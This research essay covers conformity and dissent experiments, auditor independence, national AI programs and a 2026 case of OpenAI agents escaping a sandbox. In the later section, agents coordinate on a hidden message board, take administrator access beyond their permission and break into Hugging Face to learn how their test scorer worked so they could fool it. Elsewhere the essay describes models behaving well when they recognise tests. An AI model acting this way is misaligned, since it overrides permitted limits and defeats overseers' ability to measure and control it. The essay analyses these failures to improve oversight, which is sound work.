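In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed groups of students a line and asked each of them to say aloud which of three other lines was the same length. All but one of the students in each group were working for Asch, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the real subject's turn. In those rounds the real subjects gave the wrong answer about a third of the time, while people judging the lines alone almost never made a mistake.

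Asch then had one of his helpers give the correct answer. With this single ally, subjects made only about a quarter as many errors. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth adds that even a challenger who is wrong frees other people to disagree, because the majority's power depends on unanimity.

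The main result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 subjects, each facing five helpers. The error rate was 33 percent, but fell to 25 percent among subjects paid for correct answers. When the group gave opinions on political statements instead, 38 percent of subjects' answers conformed to the group's. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a 2019 study in Bosnia and Herzegovina that found an error rate of 35.4 percent.

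An ally therefore seems to have reduced conformity more than money did, although the two experiments were about 70 years apart. PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch’s classic conformity experiments* quotes the researchers' caution that their subjects were students and the payments were small. In a crash program, rewards often favor agreement, which would presumably increase conformity.

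Secrecy can also make allies harder to find, since a scientist with a doubt may not be allowed to ask people in the next building whether they share it. But an ally only makes it easier to speak, and decision-makers may still not listen. Arnold Thompson backed Roger Boisjoly's objections the night before the Challenger launch, and their managers overruled them both.

### Can a manager appoint a dissenter?

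A manager who wants dissent could assign someone to argue the other side. Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether such a devil's advocate works as well as a person who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but were written in advance. Two of the three agreed with her that the compensation should be low. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked him to. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

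Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate seemed mainly to make them think of more arguments for the view they already held, while the sincere dissenter made them consider the case more broadly.

Those participants did not know what the devil's advocate believed, which might have explained the difference. So Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, told some participants that the devil's advocate agreed with his assigned position, told others that he disagreed with it, and told the rest nothing about his views. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one said to agree with his assigned position. Apparently people discount an argument when they know somebody assigned it.

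Devil's advocates may still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups using dialectic inquiry, in which people debate two opposing plans. The experiment compared two artificial kinds of dissent, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth's results.

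None of these experiments tested whether a group found a dangerous mistake. But if the results carry over, the red team that Toby Ord suggested for the ignition calculation should have included physicists who actually doubted it. An inspector's sincerity matters less when the inspector uses a measuring instrument and anyone can check the readings.

### Trainees and unsafe orders

Medical researchers have more closely reproduced the situation of a junior engineer in a crash program by having a senior doctor give a wrong order in a simulator. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students learned to burn tissue before cutting it, then assisted at a simulated operation. The surgeon told a random half of them things like "Your opinion is important" and told the rest to do as he said and save their questions for next time. Later he ordered every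 student to cut without burning. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82 percent) questioned the order and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30 percent) in the discouraged group.

A difference of 52 percentage points is very large and unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few students. But no group worked with a surgeon who behaved neutrally, so we can't tell from the experiment whether encouragement helped or discouragement hurt.

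Two trials with more experienced trainees were less encouraging. Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, gave each of 34 trainees four chances to challenge clearly wrong decisions during a simulated airway emergency. The senior anesthetist was either strict or open to discussion. The typical trainee's best challenge scored 3.5 with the open senior and 3.0 with the strict one, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups challenged him poorly. A trial this small could easily miss a moderate effect, but probably not one as large as the effect on the students.

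In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor ordered anesthesia trainees to give blood to a patient who had refused all transfusions on religious grounds. Most trainees obeyed. Most did not even question the order when the experimenters had set up a less hierarchical team. Some may have privately agreed with it, since a transfusion might have saved the patient's life.

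The students had also just learned a simple rule, so they could be sure the surgeon was breaking it. A trainee in a confusing emergency has more reason to doubt himself. A friendly boss may therefore help most when the mistake is obvious, but mistakes with a new machine seldom are.

### Does training help?

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 practicing anesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. Half took the workshop before a simulated operation and half afterward. The simulation gave them reasons to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist, and the workshop made no significant difference to speaking up in any of the three situations. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that only 25 percent spoke up to the fellow anesthesiologist,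 so people also stay silent with equals.

The anesthesiologists' explanations included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions. They said a second opinion made speaking up easier, which fits Asch's result about allies.

More specific training has worked better. In *Challenging authority during an emergency* (2017), Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie found that residents taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor performed better in a simulated emergency than residents given general teamwork training. In *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (2023), Chen, Wu and Kang combined 11 studies and found that training significantly improved nurses' behavior, but not their attitudes or confidence.

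It is much less certain that any of this protects patients. *Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 34 studies, most of which had inconclusive results. The vast majority measured perceptions, or behavior in classrooms and simulators. One study looked at real workplaces, where a new forum was supposed to let staff raise concerns. The forum failed at 7 of 25 sites, and at each of these a leader had kept control of the agenda or suppressed criticism. Employees at those sites, who most needed the forum, gave up trying to speak.

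### Why a low error count can be bad news

Counting mistakes can also be a misleading way to measure success. The organizational researcher Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer medication errors, but in her 1996 study of eight hospital units, she found higher recorded error rates in the better-led ones. She attributed this to nurses there feeling safer admitting and discussing mistakes.

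Suppose staff in one ward make 20 errors a month and report 75 percent of them, while staff in another make 40 and report 25 percent. The first ward will record 15 errors and the second only 10, although the second made twice as many. A director who rewards low counts will reward the second ward and teach staff in the first to stop reporting.

Edmondson's study was small and not an experiment, so the well-led units may have differed in other ways. But *Educational interventions affecting medication error reporting*, a systematic review, found that teaching staff about reporting increased the number of reports. Lessons on reporting are unlikely to make nurses more careless, so the extra reports probably describe errors that would otherwise have gone unreported.

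Researchers disagree about whether a rise or a fall in reports is a good sign. Among the programs that O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed, one counted a fall in serious incidents and near misses as a success, while another counted a rise in reported concerns as one. Either may be right, but nobody can tell from the counts alone. To find out, somebody has to measure the errors independently of the people who report them.

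### Auditors who could afford to tell the truth

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had such a measurement. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so it could shop around for a lenient one, although the state could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

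The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
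- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also checked some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot from boilers), but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where a plant appears compliant but not unusually clean.

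| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | Engineers' particulate readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors chosen by the plants falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Around 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a given year, and adjusting for that lowers the estimated reduction to 19 points.

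Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The same firms reported more truthfully under the new incentives, so the reform did not work simply by selecting honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 mg per liter; the legal limit is 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

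The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity more than 70 percent of the time when it found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when readings were below 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore made little difference to plants that were slightly over the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average improvement, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

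The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the reformed plants got all four together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since auditors could have taken the money without reporting more accurately. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory about work that nobody measures. The repeated readings made accuracy measurable, so the regulator could safely reward it.

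The reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of perhaps $7,300, though the researchers call these figures far from definitive. Two years may also have been too short for the auditors to start colluding with the engineers who checked them.

### From simulators and factories to a secret program

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence here that independence improves reports. It was large and randomized, the auditors had money at stake, and engineers checked the reports against separate measurements. Asch's finding about unanimous groups is also solid because others have replicated it, but the subjects were answering a trivial question. The evidence that a boss's manner or a training course makes people challenge unsafe orders is weaker and more mixed.

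Simulator studies can understate or overstate how often people would speak up in real life. Trainees who stay silent in a simulator don't endanger a patient, so they have less reason to speak than in a real operation, but they also risk less by speaking. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, staff running the simulation wondered whether the actors playing doctors had been too mild, making it easier for students to object. An engineer who could lose a security clearance, and with it a career, faces a much stronger deterrent. Legal protection for whistleblowers might reduce that fear, but it would not make the engineer more certain of being right.

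Asch's subjects also knew the correct answer, or could have seen it by trusting their eyes. Experts in a classified program may honestly disagree about a hazard, and some of what looks like conformity will be reasonable deference to people who know more. An independent test is therefore more valuable in such a program than in Asch's laboratory, where anyone could have checked the answer by measuring the lines with a ruler.

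A government could easily copy parts of the Gujarat reform in a secret program by assigning reviewers from another cleared laboratory, paying them from a separate budget and having a second team repeat some of their tests. AI developers that choose their own auditors create the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat plants did, although a model's behavior is harder to measure than a plant's soot emissions.

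Gujarat's regulator would be harder for a national crash program to copy. It could cut off a plant's electricity, and it did not need the plant to meet a deadline. In a crash program, the government that receives the honest report also wants the machine. The Navy's submarine program suggests that a separate office inside the same organization can still enforce its findings, but only if it has the authority to hold up the work.

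## National AI programs: what exists, what is proposed and how far the history applies

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has announced a unified state project to build AGI. The US government runs a large program that applies AI to science, and since June it has influenced when companies release their most capable models. China's government sets national goals for AI and supports competing companies. The new US task force for keeping the country ahead in AI could result in a state project, although the government could pursue that goal without building a model itself.

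### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's order of November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order aims to speed up scientific research with AI and does not mention AGI. It requires the Department of Energy to connect supercomputers, federal datasets and robotic laboratories in one platform, where scientists can train models and have them run experiments. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the mission is supposed to double scientific productivity within a decade.

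The department chose its first 278 projects in July 2026. Exchange Monitor's *DOE picks 278 projects for the Genesis Mission* reports that universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. According to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), the largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a project that aims to halve the time it takes to develop nuclear reactors and the cost of running them.

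By October the total had reached 297. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation of a fusion device and a larger database of RNA structures as work on "Super Intelligence". These are ordinary scientific projects that use AI, while the term normally means AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field.

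Genesis is also much smaller than the Manhattan Project, its model. Chessen and Martell (2025) put the yearly cost of the Manhattan Project at about 0.4 percent of the US economy, or $100 billion today. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports $293 million in research funding, about 0.3 percent of that amount. Nuclear News mentions $5 billion in federal commitments, which would be 5 percent even if the government spent it all in one year.

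The program has hundreds of teams, most of them at universities, so one mistaken idea is unlikely to mislead them all. Its reporting rules are a weaker safeguard against error. The energy secretary must report to the president every year on the platform's status, its integration with laboratories, its users, research results, partnerships and any further powers the mission needs. The order does not require reports on failed projects or hazards. The secretary could include them anyway, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that people will neglect work nobody asks about. Critics have also accused Darío Gil, who leads the mission, of diverting money to it from other research. Zhang reports that Gil disputes this.

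### Federal control over releases

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Two months later Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Because the tests concern hacking ability, a badly aligned model that was poor at hacking would not be covered.

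On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos and another model, Fable. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic withdrew both. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department regularly sends chip exporters such letters about particular customers, but had never issued one this broad.

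Anthropic said the government was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The company considered these flaws minor and common to other models. The government lifted its controls at the end of June, and Fable was available again on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Just Security notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it had caught a real hazard or overreacted. An official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

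OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly refuse such requests after what happened to Anthropic. The center is a political opponent of the administration, but FAI, another think tank, reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

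These actions gave the government something close to the power to stop private developers. Unlike the officials who could have stopped the launch at Baikonur, the Commerce Department doesn't answer to the people it would stop, and its letter took effect immediately. But a safety check also needs conditions written in advance, and outsiders have not seen any. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, said the government had not hired the experts it needed for this work and called its approvals "almost vibes-based". A company that fears an unexplained shutdown also has less reason to tell the government about a jailbreak it has found.

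### China's plans and China's companies

China's central government, the State Council, published its main plan for AI in 2017, with the goal of making the country the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also called for market-led development, with companies choosing which technical approaches to pursue. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Neither document creates a unified AGI project.

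A Cipher Brief commentary describes Chinese AI as a fiercely competitive business. MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad, while Alibaba gives its Qwen models away to attract cloud computing customers. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) puts more emphasis on the state, and credits China with learning from the bomb project to invest steadily in talent and research. Both can be right, since a government can pay to train scientists who then work for rival companies, and neither account rules out a secret project.

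The adoption targets are more like the steel targets of 1958 than the Manhattan Project. A local official who has to report 70 percent adoption could count an office as an adopter even if nobody there uses its chatbot. That might waste money and mislead Beijing about how useful AI is, but it is a different danger from a laboratory hiding a failed safety test.

### Proposals for something larger

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended what it called a Manhattan Project-like program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Its specific suggestions included long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, so the result might look more like the defense industry than like Los Alamos. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other forms a national project could take, including nationalizing the companies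 or building a separate government laboratory.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought startups could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies or be trusted to manage superintelligence. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. Supporters of public ownership have different reasons. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the state to take AI away from "oligarchs".

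CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* praises the Army for building and guarding the secret cities where scientists made the first bomb. In one of those cities, Oak Ridge, the Army's secrecy put its own workers in danger.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose modeling a national AGI program on Apollo. They argue that the bomb project had a single, secret military purpose, while AGI would be useful throughout society and people will adopt it only if they trust it. Their public, civilian program would fund safety research, uses such as health care and education, and technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also build power plants and pursue diplomacy with China to avoid a militarized race.

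Funding neglected approaches is a good idea for the same reason that Nelson's air force builds two prototypes. Their argument about trust is less certain. They blame the public's distrust of nuclear power on its association with weapons and fear of radiation, but reactor accidents must also have contributed. Everyone could see Apollo reach its single goal, but the leaders of a program with so many goals could always point to one that was going well. Openness would let outsiders criticize the program, but Apollo also relied on independent review inside NASA.

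### Why one project might be safer

A single national project would end the race between American companies. In one version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, no team knows its own capability or any other team's, skill matters as much as cutting corners, and enmity between teams is total. With five American teams and one Chinese team, the risk of disaster in this version is 1 − 1/6, or 83 percent. If the five American teams merge, two teams remain and the risk falls to 50 percent.

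The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the model treats all rivals as equally hostile. An American company would presumably rather lose to another American company than to a Chinese one. The merger would therefore remove the milder rivalries and leave the most dangerous one. An international project, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores, could remove that one too, but rival governments would first have to agree to it.

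A single project could also be easier to guard, since spies would have fewer targets. But despite the Manhattan Project's extreme secrecy, Soviet spies learned enough there to speed up their country's bomb. A central AGI project would be an obvious target and might employ more people than any one AI company does now.

The best argument for centralizing AI development is that a director who learned of a serious hazard could halt all frontier training in the country with one order. Safety would then no longer depend on every company judging its own systems correctly. Companies that fear losing customers to a rival may find it much harder to stop together.

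However, the Commerce Department's letter shows that a government can withdraw a model it doesn't own. A government could also give regulators a similar power over training runs, and they would not have promised the president an AGI, as a central director probably would have.

Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a research note for Forethought, found it very unclear whether centralizing western AGI development would be good overall. They tentatively guessed that it would be bad, because it would give too few people too much power. They also thought China might respond by speeding up its own work. They added that teams could still race inside a single project, and that competing companies have a reason to examine each other's systems for faults.

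Gibbons also worries that the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people, much as an American president can launch nuclear weapons on their own authority. This is a good reason to require more than one person's consent. But a central project would not solve the problem if it only replaced several chief executives with one director.

### Racing against a rival who isn't there

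Some critics doubt that there is an AI race to win. Germany gave up its atomic bomb program in 1942, three years before the Manhattan Project finished. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and the United States hurried to build its own. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, later recalled a 1961 estimate that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, when the United States had about 40. If that estimate was right, the United States had hurried mostly because its earlier estimates were wrong.

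Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that Americans may be misreading China's AI priorities in a similar way. It quotes the policy researcher Samm Sacks, who says of Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Companies that want government contracts or lighter regulation therefore gain from describing China as a threat.

These examples show that a government should find out what its rival is doing before starting a crash program. They don't show that rivals are usually imaginary. American officials have also underestimated a rival, when they expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build the bomb it tested in 1949. The competition in AI is partly visible, because anyone can download and test the Qwen models. But outsiders can't easily see whether the Chinese government plans to take over its leading companies and sprint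 toward AGI. An American project might make that more likely.

### Where the bomb analogy breaks down

In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". But the first Manhattan Project had a definite goal and a good theory of how to reach it. Physicists knew they had to bring enough uranium-235 or plutonium together quickly enough, and measurements could show that a design was wrong. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the simplest kind of bomb. Los Alamos abandoned that design for plutonium within months, despite having put a great deal of work into it.

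AI developers have no comparable theory. They can often predict how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but they can't infer from this which abilities it will gain or what it will try to do. Mythos's hacking ability led an administration that opposed AI regulation to write new rules within two months. Khan thought the concerns were predictable, and perhaps they were in general terms. But someone writing the conditions for a gate needs to know which model will be dangerous, and that is harder to predict.

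Tests are also less reliable. A uranium bomb behaves the same way in a test as in a war, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in one out of 100 tasks. In 300 test runs, the chance of seeing this at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. If the model recognizes 90 percent of the tests and behaves well in those, only 30 runs can reveal the problem, and the chance falls to 26 percent. Running more tests of the same kind helps little if the model recognizes nearly all of them.

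Alignment may have more in common with Soviet farming than with Soviet physics, because its failures are easier to explain away. A developer can blame a model's misbehavior on an unusual request or a careless user, much as Lysenko could blame a poor harvest on the weather. Capabilities are easier to check, for example by seeing whether a program runs. A national project might therefore correct mistakes about its models' capabilities quickly but mistakes about their safety slowly.

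Some AI errors are easy to reverse. Anthropic could withdraw Mythos and Fable immediately because customers used them over the internet. It could not have recalled a stolen copy or undone an attack that a model had already carried out. The closest precedent for such irreversible errors is the calculation about igniting the atmosphere, because the physicists had to be right before the test. But they were asking one narrow question, and they could get an upper limit by overestimating the danger at every uncertain step. Nobody knows how to calculate a similar limit for what a very capable AI system might do.

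AI also differs from the bomb in where the experts work. The American government paid for the bomb project from early on and brought together scientists from universities and industry, most of whom had no competing product to sell. Poneman (2024) argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that it is too late for governments to monopolize AI, whose leading developers are outside government. A national project would have to contract with those developers or hire their staff.

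Independent review would be difficult whether the government relied on companies for advice or ran a single secret project. Company advisers assessing the danger would often own shares in the companies they assessed. If a secret project hired the best researchers from every company, few people outside it would know enough to check its work.

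## AI companies under pressure: warnings, tests and dismissals in 2026

The researchers a national AI project would have to hire already face deadlines and close rivals at private companies. Events at those companies in 2026 provide evidence about commercial pressure without state command. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, and most of it concerns OpenAI, whose accident drew the most attention.

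### Six weeks of signals

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models ran as agents, which work through long tasks without a person directing each step. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

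Staff had several chances to notice the problem. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

- Late May: An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. It also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- June 27: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
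- July 4–7: The agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. Security staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it, made repairs, and let the hacking tests resume.
- July 8–13: Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face.
- July 16–17: Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
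- July 19–21: Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It found that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly.

The observation in late May failed as a safety report because it didn't reach the people who needed it. The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board or did not see why it mattered, although two groups of their colleagues had already come across it. On June 27 the information did reach people who could have recommended a halt, but they advised against one. The tests resumed on July 7, before anyone understood what the agents' cooperation meant for containing them. Requiring an explanation before restarting the tests might have prevented the break-in.

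Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone was afraid to mention the message board. The failure looks more like the five-layer model, in which warnings get lost between well-meaning people. Hindsight also makes the June decision to let the test continue look worse. If similar alerts had nearly always proved harmless, it was an ordinary judgment that went wrong.

OpenAI already had software that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior and might have caught the agents, but the company did not run it on these tests. When OpenAI later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result may overstate how well the software would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after the incident, partly with hindsight.

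In its August 26 summary, OpenAI admitted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses the weaker "could have".

### How OpenAI responded

Once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, it acted quickly. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company was delaying its next model, Astra.

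A month later OpenAI canceled the release of an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). So a company in fierce competition can still stop a product for safety reasons. But OpenAI both set the bar and judged the model against it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by Koch and two other supporters of whistleblowers, says that OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra even though its own documentation described that model as harder to monitor.

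OpenAI also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas the June 27 test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. On the night before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof shifted the other way, onto the engineers who wanted to delay. The new rule will cause some needless pauses, and it hasn't yet been tested when executives badly want to meet a launch date.

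Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behavior. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and let them talk to staff. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the hacking test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the test answers, which press accounts had said they were trying to steal.

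However, OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which leaves out the observation in May, the alert in June and the decision to restart the tests. The outsiders could therefore check what the agents did, but the account of what the staff did comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Like Gujarat's plants, which chose their own auditors, OpenAI chose its reviewers, and it also chose the dates they reviewed.

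### Two employees' emails

On September 29 the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. OpenAI's account had left this out. The article, reprinted as The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), reports that executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company took no extra precautions in response, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report.

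The evidence about this one exchange is fairly strong, because the reporters saw the messages and the employees were worried about monitoring, which OpenAI later admitted was missing from the tests. If the account is accurate, a release date weakened a safety check even though no government had asked for speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning about deadlines predicts this result when quality is hard to observe.

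It is much weaker evidence about how OpenAI usually treats warnings. Suppose employees send executives 100 safety warnings a year and the executives act on 90. After an accident, a reporter looking for an ignored warning can find one among the other ten. The reporter could have written the same article if the executives had acted on only ten. Nobody has published figures for how many warnings employees send, and how many executives act on, at any AI company.

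### Three dismissals

On October 1, two days after the *Times* article, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety and alignment researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. All three had been posting publicly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

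OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and breached its trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research.

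The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that they had followed the working norms of the time. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. According to Koch, Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes.

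Both sides may be partly right. A company that holds dangerous technology has good reasons to control who learns about it, and employees can break confidentiality rules while trying to make the technology safer. To settle the dispute, an outsider would have to see what the three shared and what the rules allowed. The timing looks bad for OpenAI but doesn't establish a motive.

The effect on other employees depends less on the motive. In their letter, the three describe former colleagues as afraid to speak, and warn that if normal conduct can suddenly lead to dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They have an obvious interest in saying so. Still, an engineer, like the American consul in Hue, doesn't need to hear a threat to hold back. One who can't tell what the three did wrong may decide that it is safest to stop calling METR.

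The penalty was also far milder than those in the historical cases. Soviet geneticists who lost their posts in 1948 could not publish an open letter and have it reported in newspapers around the world. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, so open disagreement had been common at the company. The number of employees who would sign a similar petition now would be a better measure of the damage than the dismissals.

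Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI about the case on October 29. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and pointed out that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated August 31, had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. The new letter set a deadline of November 13 but, unlike a subpoena, did not require an answer. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

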